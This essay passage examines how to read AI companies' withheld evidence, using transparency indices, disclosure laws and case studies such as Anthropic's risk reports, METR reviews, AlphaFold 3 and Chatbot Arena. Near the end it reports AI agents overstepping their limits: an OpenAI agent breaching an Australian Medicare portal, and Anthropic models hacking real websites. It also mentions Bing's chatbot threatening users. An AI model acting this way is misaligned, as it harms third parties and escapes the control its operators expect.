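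Privilege, a legal right to keep certain information out of court, is another exception. The Fourth Circuit's *Farnsworth Cannon, Inc. v. Alton B. Grimes* (1980) concerned a contractor that accused a US Navy employee of getting its contracts cancelled for personal reasons. The Navy, which was not a party to the suit, invoked the privilege for military secrets. The judges quoted an evidence handbook's rule that such material is unavailable "as though a witness had died". Under that rule, neither side may draw an inference from the material's absence, but a party that needed it to prove its case will still lose. The full court later ordered the case dismissed, but the rule shows how withheld evidence can leave a claim unsupported without being grounds for suspicion.

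Some legal privileges protect silence for reasons that have little to do with how informative it is. According to *Adverse Inferences*, part of an American treatise on evidence, the US Constitution bars comment on a defendant's refusal to testify in criminal cases but not in civil ones. A refusal is no more informative in a civil case, but courts ignore it in criminal trials to protect the accused. Lawyers' confidentiality gets similar protection. McGuireWoods' *Can Withholding Privileged Communications Support an “Adverse Inference”?* describes a 2020 case in which an employee asked a federal court to draw an inference against his railway employer because it had withheld emails. The court refused because attorney-client privilege covered the emails, although courts in the same circuit do draw inferences from the use of some other privileges in civil cases. Lay readers are not bound by these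 rules and may reasonably be suspicious of a silence that a jury would have to ignore.

Trade secrets get less protection in Europe. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) governs compensation for defective products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. *Agents IA* (2026), an article on the French AI news site ActuIA, explains that the directive will make companies that sell AI agents under their own brand liable for harm to people, but not for money an agent loses. The directive also covers some property damage and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Once an injured person has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can require the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company may try to rebut that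 presumption.

A company can't avoid this by citing its trade secrets. Judges must consider them when deciding how much disclosure is proportionate, and can order measures to keep them confidential. Those measures make disclosure less risky for the company, while the presumption makes silence riskier. But a court only has to decide who should bear a loss, and it can order a company to produce its files. A reader who wants to know whether a product is dangerous has no such power, and shouldn't treat a legal presumption as a finding.

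### Who gains from a demand for proof?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the common advice not to restrict AI until there is good evidence of harm can favour the companies that control the evidence. They criticise, among others, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, which holds that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies, the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard.

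Casper and colleagues give several reasons to think that the available evidence understates the risks. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023, users found that it sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Companies also have reason not to write dangers down. They quote legal guidance warning that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could later help an opposing lawyer, and note that companies have sometimes lost cases over such documents, as Ford did in 1981. Industries have also used calls for more research to delay regulation, most famously over tobacco and climate change.

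Disclosure theory supports the core of this argument. A legislator who will act only on published proof of harm resembles a receiver who sees a blank message and guesses that the hidden number is in the middle of the range. Faced with such a legislator, a company does best to withhold alarming results and to avoid tests it suspects would produce them.

The historical argument is weaker. The tobacco and fossil fuel cases are famous because the dangers were real, so they can't show how often a demand for more evidence was justified. The paper quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called the demand for scientific proof "usually the first reaction of the guilty". That may be true, but the innocent may react the same way, in which case the likelihood ratio is close to one. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors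 had business ties that it did not disclose. That is a fair reason to read the article more carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the proposed standard is good.

Companies also don't control all the evidence. Users discovered the Bing chatbot's behaviour without Microsoft's help. Victims, journalists and researchers can document a product's failures when it harms people in public. The argument is strongest for the causes of such failures, which only the company can investigate properly, and for unreleased models that a company uses internally.

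The best reply to Casper and colleagues is that silence doesn't establish danger either. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model in ten is dangerous and that disclosure is so costly that no developer publishes its evidence. A rule banning every model without published proof of safety would block nine safe models for each dangerous one. The rule could still be good if one dangerous release did more harm than blocking nine safe models, but someone would have to argue that by comparing the harms. The developers' silence wouldn't support the argument, because they would all be silent whatever their evidence showed.

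Casper and colleagues largely accept this. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Their fifteen proposals include registering advanced models, assessing risks internally and through third parties, and reporting incidents. Developers would give the authorities full documents and the public redacted ones.

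These proposals address both reasons why silence is hard to interpret. A developer required to assess a risk can't plausibly claim to have no evidence about it. Confidential reporting to a regulator harms a developer less than publication does, because competitors don't see the report. Casper and colleagues respond to two possible objections, that such rules are burdensome and that they will lead to stricter ones. They say that the largest developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers to adopt them. They say less about the risk that a regulator leaks a trade secret, which is the concern a developer is most likely to raise.

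The disagreement is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors also call for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting but, according to Casper and colleagues, don't specify what regulators should do to bring these about. Casper and colleagues have the better case on that point, because if reporting is voluntary, the developers with the most worrying results have the least reason to take part.

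## What do AI companies withhold, and which of their reasons are good?

How much a reader should worry about a refusal to publish depends partly on what the source would lose by publishing. AI companies cite several possible losses, and one that justifies withholding one kind of information may not justify withholding another. This section therefore starts with what they withhold.

The best survey is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities started in 2023. A foundation model is a large AI model, like those behind chatbots, that people can adapt to many tasks. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. The indicators include 34 on how the company built its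 flagship model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its use and effects. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

### What companies keep back

Eight of the 13 companies kept their flagship model's weights closed. Anyone who has the weights can run, test and alter a model without the developer's permission, so a company that keeps them closed withholds the model itself as well as information about it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the four highest-ranked models in September 2026 were all closed. None of 16 notable models with downloadable weights came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

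Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about what went into their models and what happened after release.

| Area | Average share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| Size and makeup of the training data | 15% |
| Amount and type of use | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and water | 26% |
| Who uses the model and for what | 29% |
| Where the training data came from | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
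| Capabilities | 40% |
| Rules for acceptable use | 69% |

Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computing power they used for the final training run. About half the companies described the stages of training and the purpose of each, fewer than in earlier years.

Companies often publish test results, but outsiders can seldom check them. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only two of those released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. This is a serious gap, because a model trained on the questions can score well by reproducing memorized answers. Only four companies published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their model.

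The Index is less informative about incidents and unreleased models. Some indicators cover whether a company discloses security breaches and misuse, but each company's score concerns a single released model. A company may use a more capable model internally for months without the public knowing that it exists.

### Did companies become more secretive?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the first edition's 37. Scores ranged from 14, for xAI and the image company Midjourney, to 95 for IBM. Stanford titled its announcement *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). These were still the most recent scores in early December 2026.

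Most of the 17-point fall came from a change in which companies the team scored. The nine companies in both editions fell by only about six points on average, from about 55 to 49. The five that left after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four that joined in 2025 averaged below 22. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

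Even those six points are hard to interpret, because the team also made the indicators stricter. It wrote 55 new ones, altered 36 and left only nine unchanged. It also changed how it gathered information. In 2024 every company prepared its own report, often disclosing things it had never published before. In 2025 the team had to compile the reports for Anthropic and the French company Mistral, and reports it compiled scored about half as much as the others. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, the largest drop. The average of the remaining eight companies fell by only about two points, partly because large gains by IBM and Writer offset losses elsewhere.

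Changes in particular disclosures are better evidence of selective withholding. AI21 Labs reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens (units of text) in its 2024 disclosure but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI used to name Microsoft Azure as its computing provider but later stopped. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

The scores are also weak evidence that a company's claims are true. Each indicator is worth one point, so a company earns as much for disclosing its water use as for disclosing its risk test results.

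Ten of the 23 companies the team approached did not take part and received no score. One of them said such transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses. That is a weak excuse, because the three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to other businesses.

### Competition and safety in the same sentence

AI companies published much more about their models before 2023. In March of that year, OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model available to the public. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* contained exam results and a long discussion of risks but nothing about the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI explained the omissions briefly, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

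Secrecy to protect OpenAI's lead over Google would mainly benefit OpenAI, but keeping a dangerous technology from spreading might benefit everyone. Readers of the report couldn't tell which details OpenAI was withholding for which reason. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

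In 2025, Google still gave commercial and security reasons together. It told Wan and colleagues that figures for computing power could show competitors how it builds its models and help "bad actors" reverse-engineer them and find security vulnerabilities. Google did at least give different reasons for different omissions. It cited the danger that attackers would plant harmful material in its sources of training data, and the lack of a standard way to measure environmental effects. Anthropic gave the same reason for all 27 of the indicators on which it declined to disclose anything, which was "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". This at least doesn't present a commercial interest as a public service, but readers can't tell from it whether the withheld information is valuable or embarrassing.

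### Six reasons for secrecy

A company's reason for withholding material can be good in two ways. It can be an innocent explanation, if a company with sound claims and reassuring results would have withheld the same material. Lay readers mainly need this kind of reason when deciding whether to trust a company. A reason can also justify the secrecy, if publishing the material would do the public more harm than good. Legislators need this justification when deciding what companies must publish.

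Competition explains much of what AI companies withhold. Even an honest company that spends billions of dollars finding a better way to train models would be foolish to give it away. This reason covers training methods, architecture, the mixture of training data and perhaps the amount of computing power. It doesn't cover safety test results, since a rival who learns that a model helped testers plan a cyberattack hasn't learned how to build that model. A bad result might drive away customers, which a company with a good result wouldn't have to worry about, but that kind of competitive harm doesn't justify withholding the result.

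Wan and colleagues argue that secrecy about how companies build models is largely a choice, because some companies disclose so much. IBM met all 34 indicators in this area and published the cost of its model, about $10 million. But IBM's model was small, and few rivals would have wanted to copy it. The companies that disclosed least about computing power made the models that outsiders believe used the most. Those companies also had the most to lose from disclosure, so IBM's example doesn't show that OpenAI or Google could have been as open without losing more than IBM did.

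The danger of misuse is a good reason to withhold instructions for getting around a model's safeguards, or the answers to test questions about making pathogens. It may also be a good reason to keep the weights of a dangerous model closed, because a developer can't recall them once people have downloaded them. But it is a poor reason to hide that a danger exists or how serious it is. The US biosecurity board made a similar distinction when it recommended publishing the conclusions of the bird flu experiments without the methods.

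Companies also tend to use security to justify withholding more than it should. Google and Anthropic both cited security as a reason not to disclose some things, yet both described how they protect their weights from theft in enough detail to earn the point for it. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the companies agree a general description does little or no harm to security.

A company may also argue that publication would speed up its rivals and so bring dangerous AI closer. Unlike the ordinary commercial argument, this one concerns harm to the public. It can justify withholding a discovery about how to train models faster or make them more capable, but not information that rivals already have. It rarely justifies withholding an overall conclusion, such as an estimate of how fast a company's models are improving.

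This is the hardest of the six reasons for an outsider to assess. To show that a discovery would be dangerous in other hands, the company might have to describe it. A company with purely commercial motives would also withhold the discovery, and Anthropic gave both this reason and a commercial one for its redactions to METR's assessment. The argument also depends on the company being trustworthy with the discovery, which it goes on using. Readers who doubt that have reason to give the argument less weight as a justification, though the company may still be sincere.

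Privacy is a good reason not to publish people's conversations with a chatbot or personal details in the training data, but it doesn't excuse a lack of statistics. Anthropic has published findings from a million consumer conversations without releasing the conversations. No company had given detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model, even though a total reveals nothing about any individual.

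Contracts may oblige a company to keep a supplier's prices or a customer's plans secret. Outsiders can sometimes check this excuse with the other party, as reporters did with Surgisphere's supposed hospitals. The excuse applies only to information the contract covers, and a company that agreed to the secrecy clause shares responsibility for it. Wan and colleagues generally gave a company the point if it explained which contract prevented disclosure. This is sensible because the reader then knows what is missing and why.

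Fear of lawsuits probably explains much of the silence about training data, though Google didn't give it as a reason. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for copying their work, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The same fear can discourage companies from writing down risks, as Casper and colleagues noted. Unlike the other reasons, this one applies most strongly when the facts are bad. A company that had licensed all its data would still want to avoid the expense of a weak lawsuit, but it would have less to fear than one that had used pirated books. Suppose the first company would stay silent 60% of the time and the second 95%. A reader who thought the two equally likely should then raise the chance of piracy from 50% to about 61% on learning that a company is silent. So silence is some ground for suspicion even when fear of lawsuits explains it. This fear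 explains silence better than it justifies it, because a company's wish to avoid paying for harm it has done doesn't serve the public.

### Questions a lay reader can ask

A lay reader usually can't tell whether a particular training method is valuable or dangerous, but can still check whether a company's conduct fits the reason it gives for withholding the method.

The simplest check is whether the company's reason covers everything it withheld. OpenAI's appeal to safety might have covered GPT-4's training method, but it is hard to see how it covered every fact about the hardware. Its appeal to competition covered more of what it withheld. When a company gives one reason for many omissions, it helps to ask who could use each piece of information, and for what. Any omission the reason doesn't cover amounts to an unexplained refusal.

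Another test of a company's reasons is whether it also withholds favourable results of the same kind. The industry as a whole looks selective, since 12 of 13 companies published capability results at release but only four published risk results. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help to sell a product, while risk results can invite lawsuits. Some companies may not have tested for risks, which would be a different failing. OpenAI was less selective than most with GPT-4, publishing several unflattering findings alongside the model's exam scores.

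Companies can often protect a secret and still publish a summary, share a less precise figure or show the full material to a reviewer readers have reason to trust. A company that refuses even a confidential review invites the same suspicion as Surgisphere did. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh secrecy against scientific value. Such a promise is useful only if the company later names the reviewers and lets them report what they found.

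Most good reasons for withholding also stop applying eventually. Researchers who find a flaw in software commonly keep it secret for a fixed period, often 90 days, so that the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, it still hadn't published the model's size, although many rival models had overtaken GPT-4 and the competitive reason for secrecy had become much weaker. Some dangers don't fade, and nobody should expect a company to publish a recipe for a pathogen after ten years. But a company can usually say what would have to change before it published, and one that can't has probably not thought much about its reason.

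These questions work only when readers know that something is missing. Readers can see when a company blacks out part of a page, but not when it leaves a test out of a summary. A company could also get past these questions by withholding a few harmless successes along with its failures.

### Secrecy without a product

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied how to make highly capable AI systems safe, is a useful comparison because it had no product to protect. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its results would from then on be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep a result internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release it, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

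Soares worried that a better theoretical understanding of AI could help people build more powerful systems before anyone knew how to control them. He also wanted researchers to be able to follow an idea without stopping to consider whether it was safe to publish or how to explain it to outsiders. The fear of speeding up dangerous AI can evidently be sincere, since MIRI had nothing to sell and acted on that fear even though doing so somewhat hurt its reputation. That makes the same argument a little more believable from a company, though a company also has a commercial motive for secrecy.

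The fear of speeding up AI explains only some of what MIRI withheld. Because secrecy was the default, staff could withhold harmless results along with dangerous ones when nobody had sorted them. The wish to save researchers' time explains the rest, but that is a much more ordinary reason, which most academics could also give.

MIRI does well on the question about favourable results, because its policy applied to successes as much as failures. It gave up the credit that a published success would have brought. In December 2020 it announced that the research it had begun under this approach had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI could have kept this quiet if it had been using secrecy to protect its image.

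MIRI's policy does less well on the remaining questions. Donors might have learned more if MIRI had regularly shown its unpublished work to a few independent researchers who could report on its quality. The policy also had no end date, and there is less reason to hide a research programme once it has failed. Other researchers could save time by learning which approaches didn't work, though MIRI might reply that even a failed approach can contain a dangerous idea.

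Anderson's charge of arrogance mostly doesn't apply to MIRI, which seldom asked the public to accept a scientific conclusion based on hidden results. MIRI did ask donors to believe that its hidden research was promising, and donors had little besides MIRI's reputation to judge by. The research turned out badly, though there was no sign of dishonesty.

### What companies now have to publish

Until recently, AI companies decided for themselves what to publish about the dangers of their models. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now limit that choice. The two American laws apply to developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and place most duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, roughly what others call foundation models. Companies can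 comply with it by signing a voluntary code of practice or by other means.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties apply since August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
| What the public gets | The company's plan for managing catastrophic risk, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model | Much the same | A summary of the training data and, where needed to assess or reduce the gravest risks, summaries of the safety plan and model report |
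| What only officials get | Serious incidents, and risks from models used internally | Much the same | Technical documentation and the full safety reports |
| Grounds for removing material | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Protecting safety and security measures, and sensitive commercial information |
| Must the company publicly justify a removal? | Yes | Yes | No |

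California's redaction clause is the most useful part for a lay reader, who can use it to check whether a company's stated reason fits each redaction. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company may remove only what is "necessary" to protect one of the interests listed in the law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. New York's bill, as published by the State Senate, copies this clause almost word for word.

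The permitted grounds cover some of the six reasons better than others. Competition falls under trade secrets, and misuse under cybersecurity or public safety. A company worried about speeding up rivals could cite either trade secrets or public safety. Privacy counts where a privacy law applies. Fear of lawsuits is not a permitted ground.

Contracts are more complicated. Andrea Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, notes that nondisclosure agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires. Some disclosures under the Californian law are optional, so that exception probably wouldn't protect a company that made them. The law also mentions only the developer's own trade secrets. To withhold a supplier's secrets, a developer may have to argue that some other law requires it, and Martinez finds it unclear how much the developer could then redact. A firm legal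 duty to publish would remove much of this difficulty, because a company could tell its suppliers that it had no choice.

The duty to justify a redaction has weaknesses. The company writes its own justification, and neither law requires an official to approve it first. The duty also covers only documents the company publishes to comply with the law, so it probably doesn't apply to an outside evaluator's report such as METR's. Most importantly, companies have to publish only summaries of their risk assessments, so a company that leaves out an awkward result hasn't redacted anything and may owe no explanation. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a serious omission, but a prosecutor would first have to learn about it.

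Neither law covers much of what the Transparency Index measures. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. They don't require companies to publish anything about training data, computing power or model size, so OpenAI could release a document as sparse on those points as the GPT-4 report and still comply.

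The California and New York legislatures also gave up stronger requirements. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments removed risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure. Companies instead send summaries to a state office, usually every three months, and these are exempt from public records requests. New York's governor signed a version in December 2025 that would have required an annual independent audit, with a redacted report for the public. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law of March 2026 dropped the audit and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for the largest developers. By March 2026, the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

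European law gives officials more information than it gives the public. The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. Training data is one of the most opaque areas in the Index, and Wan and colleagues expect the requirement to raise scores in future editions. Most other documentation goes to the EU's AI Office on request, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that the code only recommends making it public.

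The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), drafted by independent experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, applies to the most capable models of companies that sign the code. These companies agree to give the AI Office full reports on each model's risks, and to publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce those risks. They may cut sensitive commercial information from the public versions without saying what they cut or why. A reader in Europe therefore has less information than one in California for judging a company's reasons, even though European officials may see far more of the evidence.

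European officials now have considerable power to obtain information that AI companies withhold. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The EU AI Act requires officials to protect any trade secrets they receive, so the public may never see much of what the companies tell them.

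## What did withheld AI evidence show when it came to light?

Outsiders can rarely compare an AI company's public claim with the evidence behind it. But occasionally an evaluator reads the private version of a document, other researchers rebuild a secret method, or the company publishes something it had withheld. In the cases known so far, the main public claims were rarely plainly false, but several were too reassuring or too flattering.

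### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models as of 15 July. It covered, among other things, the risk that AI could speed up AI research until nobody could control the progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports the company's public position that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

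Doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubled pace of progress as a threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's explanation that reaching it would be a potential early warning, not a sign that the danger had arrived. He also quotes the precautions Anthropic planned to complete by the time its models reached it, such as logging all critical AI development and having AI search the logs for problems. A company slightly below the threshold therefore has more time to prepare than one slightly above it.

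METR had read a private version of the report. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the technology commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the private one, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

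Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, so it wasn't a lie, but the company left out how unsure it was. If Anthropic saw a 35% chance (an invented number) that it had already passed 2, "not yet" would still be the more likely answer, but readers wouldn't know that the chance of the opposite was that high. Anderson warned that experts can mislead by reporting only some of what they believe, and this is a mild example. Competition doesn't excuse this omission any more than it excuses hiding safety test results.

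In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, which made the claim about the factor of 2 much less certain than it had looked in August.

The margin soon disappeared. Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment of Anthropic or seen the unredacted text. She relied on the published part, which put the pace in October at about double. Anthropic had told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. None of this proves that the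 claim was wrong in July, since the pace may have picked up afterwards, but readers who took "not yet" to mean that the threshold was far off were mistaken.

### A weak argument for a sound conclusion

METR had reviewed the same part of Anthropic's previous risk report in the spring, with a different result. That report, from February 2026, concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model.

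The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as those who put it at 1%, so even a unanimous "unlikely" would have been compatible with a substantial risk.

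Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted only those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one hadn't said.

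METR also objected to the survey's wording. Text at the top told employees that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees to change their answers, but it had read only summaries of the conversations.

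A diligent outsider could have found some of this, because Anthropic had disclosed the five original answers in the model's system card, the document it publishes about a new model's tests. But the survey questions and the missing answer were not public.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and after months of public use there were no reports of the model automating an important field. If METR had had only the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

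Some of the unpublished evidence supported Anthropic's case. The company privately gave METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, and METR thought this material made it more likely that the risk was low. A reader who assumed the worst about everything Anthropic left out would have been wrong about this material. Leaving out the examples made the public case look weaker than it was, although the miscounted answer had the opposite effect.

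Anthropic agreed to correct the sentence about the survey. METR dropped that complaint from its updated review but kept most of the others, because they concerned the argument itself.

### Two Google papers in *Nature*

Scientific papers by companies raise the older worry that a result may be less impressive than reported. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), by Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google, described a system that learns by trial and error where to place the large components of a computer chip. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human engineers, who could need months. Google had used it on its next AI chip.

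The paper was published without its code, and its main tests used Google's unpublished chip designs. Google had a good commercial reason to keep the designs secret, since a rival could have learned from them. That reason applied less clearly to the code, much of which Google released in January 2022.

The first known challenge came from inside Google. A group led by the researcher Satrajit Chatterjee wrote a paper arguing that older methods did as well or better. Google declined to publish it, saying it did not meet the company's standards, and fired Chatterjee in March 2022. *The New York Times* reported the dispute that May.

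Andrew Kahng, a chip-design specialist at the University of California San Diego, had written an admiring commentary to accompany the original paper. To test the method, his group later rebuilt parts that Google had released only as a compiled program and ran the system on public chip designs. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reported that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, usually gave better layouts. Kahng retracted his commentary that year, and *Nature* put a warning on the original paper while it investigated.

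Google's researchers replied that Kahng's group had not tested the published method. The group had skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chips first, and used much less computing power. Google had pre-trained on its own secret designs, which Kahng didn't have, but its researchers said he could have used others. In September 2024 *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum, and Google released a pre-trained version. The company says it has used the method in three generations of its AI chips.

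The claim has not been disproved, but no independent confirmation has settled it. Google's continued use of the system is decent evidence that it works, because a bad layout on an expensive chip would hurt Google more than anyone. It is weaker evidence that the system beats the best alternatives, which is what the critics dispute. To test that, outsiders would need to run the competing tools on the designs from the original paper, which are still secret. Igor Markov, who wrote the harshest published critique, also had an interest in the outcome because he worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software.

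Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs built AlphaFold 3 to predict the shapes that proteins form with other molecules, including drugs. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 with a description of the algorithm but no code, although the journal normally expects authors to provide it. Scientists could use the system through a website that limited the number of predictions a day and excluded most possible drug molecules. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, had asked for the code but not received it.

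DeepMind openly said it had a commercial reason to withhold the code, since Isomorphic wanted to use the system to develop drugs. *Nature*'s editors also mentioned the risk of biological misuse. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest, and within days DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It released the code in November 2024 and made the model's weights available to academics on request.

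AlphaFold 3's main results held up. By the time its code was released, several groups had built similar systems from the published description and reported comparable accuracy, so the method did not depend on an undisclosed technique. Later tests narrowed the claim. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025), Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and similar systems on about 2,600 structures published after the training data ended. The systems did much worse on structures unlike any in that data, which are the cases drug developers care about most. Access to the code made this test far easier to run.

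A reader who took the missing code as a sign of a bad result would have been wrong about AlphaFold 3. The commercial explanation was believable from the start, because a company with an excellent drug-discovery tool has more reason to keep it private than a company with a poor one. DeepMind also published a description of the algorithm, which competitors could use to expose a false claim. Outsiders never had a comparable way to check the results on Google's own chips.

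### Twenty-seven hidden entries

In the next case, each published number was real, but the unfavourable results were missing. Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a public ranking, which developers quote in their advertising.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. The researchers found the hidden entries by collecting conversations from the site and asking the anonymous models who had made them. Meta had tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

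Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose luck typically moves a model's score by about 10 points in either direction. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points above their true level on average. To check that luck matters, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and the two scores differed by 17 points. If the versions do differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real, but readers can't tell how much without the other 26 scores.

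The site's organisers replied that any developer could ask for private tests and that they had described the policy publicly in 2024. That answers the charge that the rules were secret, but only the developer and the site knew how many attempts lay behind a particular score.

Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, in the ranking, and it came second. The version that people could download came 32nd when the site tested it. Meta had labelled the first version as experimental, but many readers assumed its rank applied to the released model. The traditional suspicion was correct in this case, because the withheld results would have made the product look worse. Secrecy took a different form with the mathematics test FrontierMath, whose makers kept quiet about OpenAI's funding.

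### Incidents that surfaced months later

Companies also delay telling the public about harm their systems do. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that most of them dated from May or June. In one case from June, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

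Most of what the public now knows about these cases came from OpenAI, which deserves some credit for publishing them. But for most of the summer, people were deciding how much to trust such agents without knowing about these cases. Outsiders didn't know the evidence existed, so no request for it had been refused.

A company can also fail to disclose an incident because it hasn't noticed it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic unintentionally gave its models internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and that in three incidents a model hacked real websites. The company found this only when it searched its old records after the trouble at OpenAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another lapse, an eleven-month one that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. In the same report, Anthropic raised one of its February risk ratings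 from "very low" to "low", though it may well have believed the earlier rating when it gave it.

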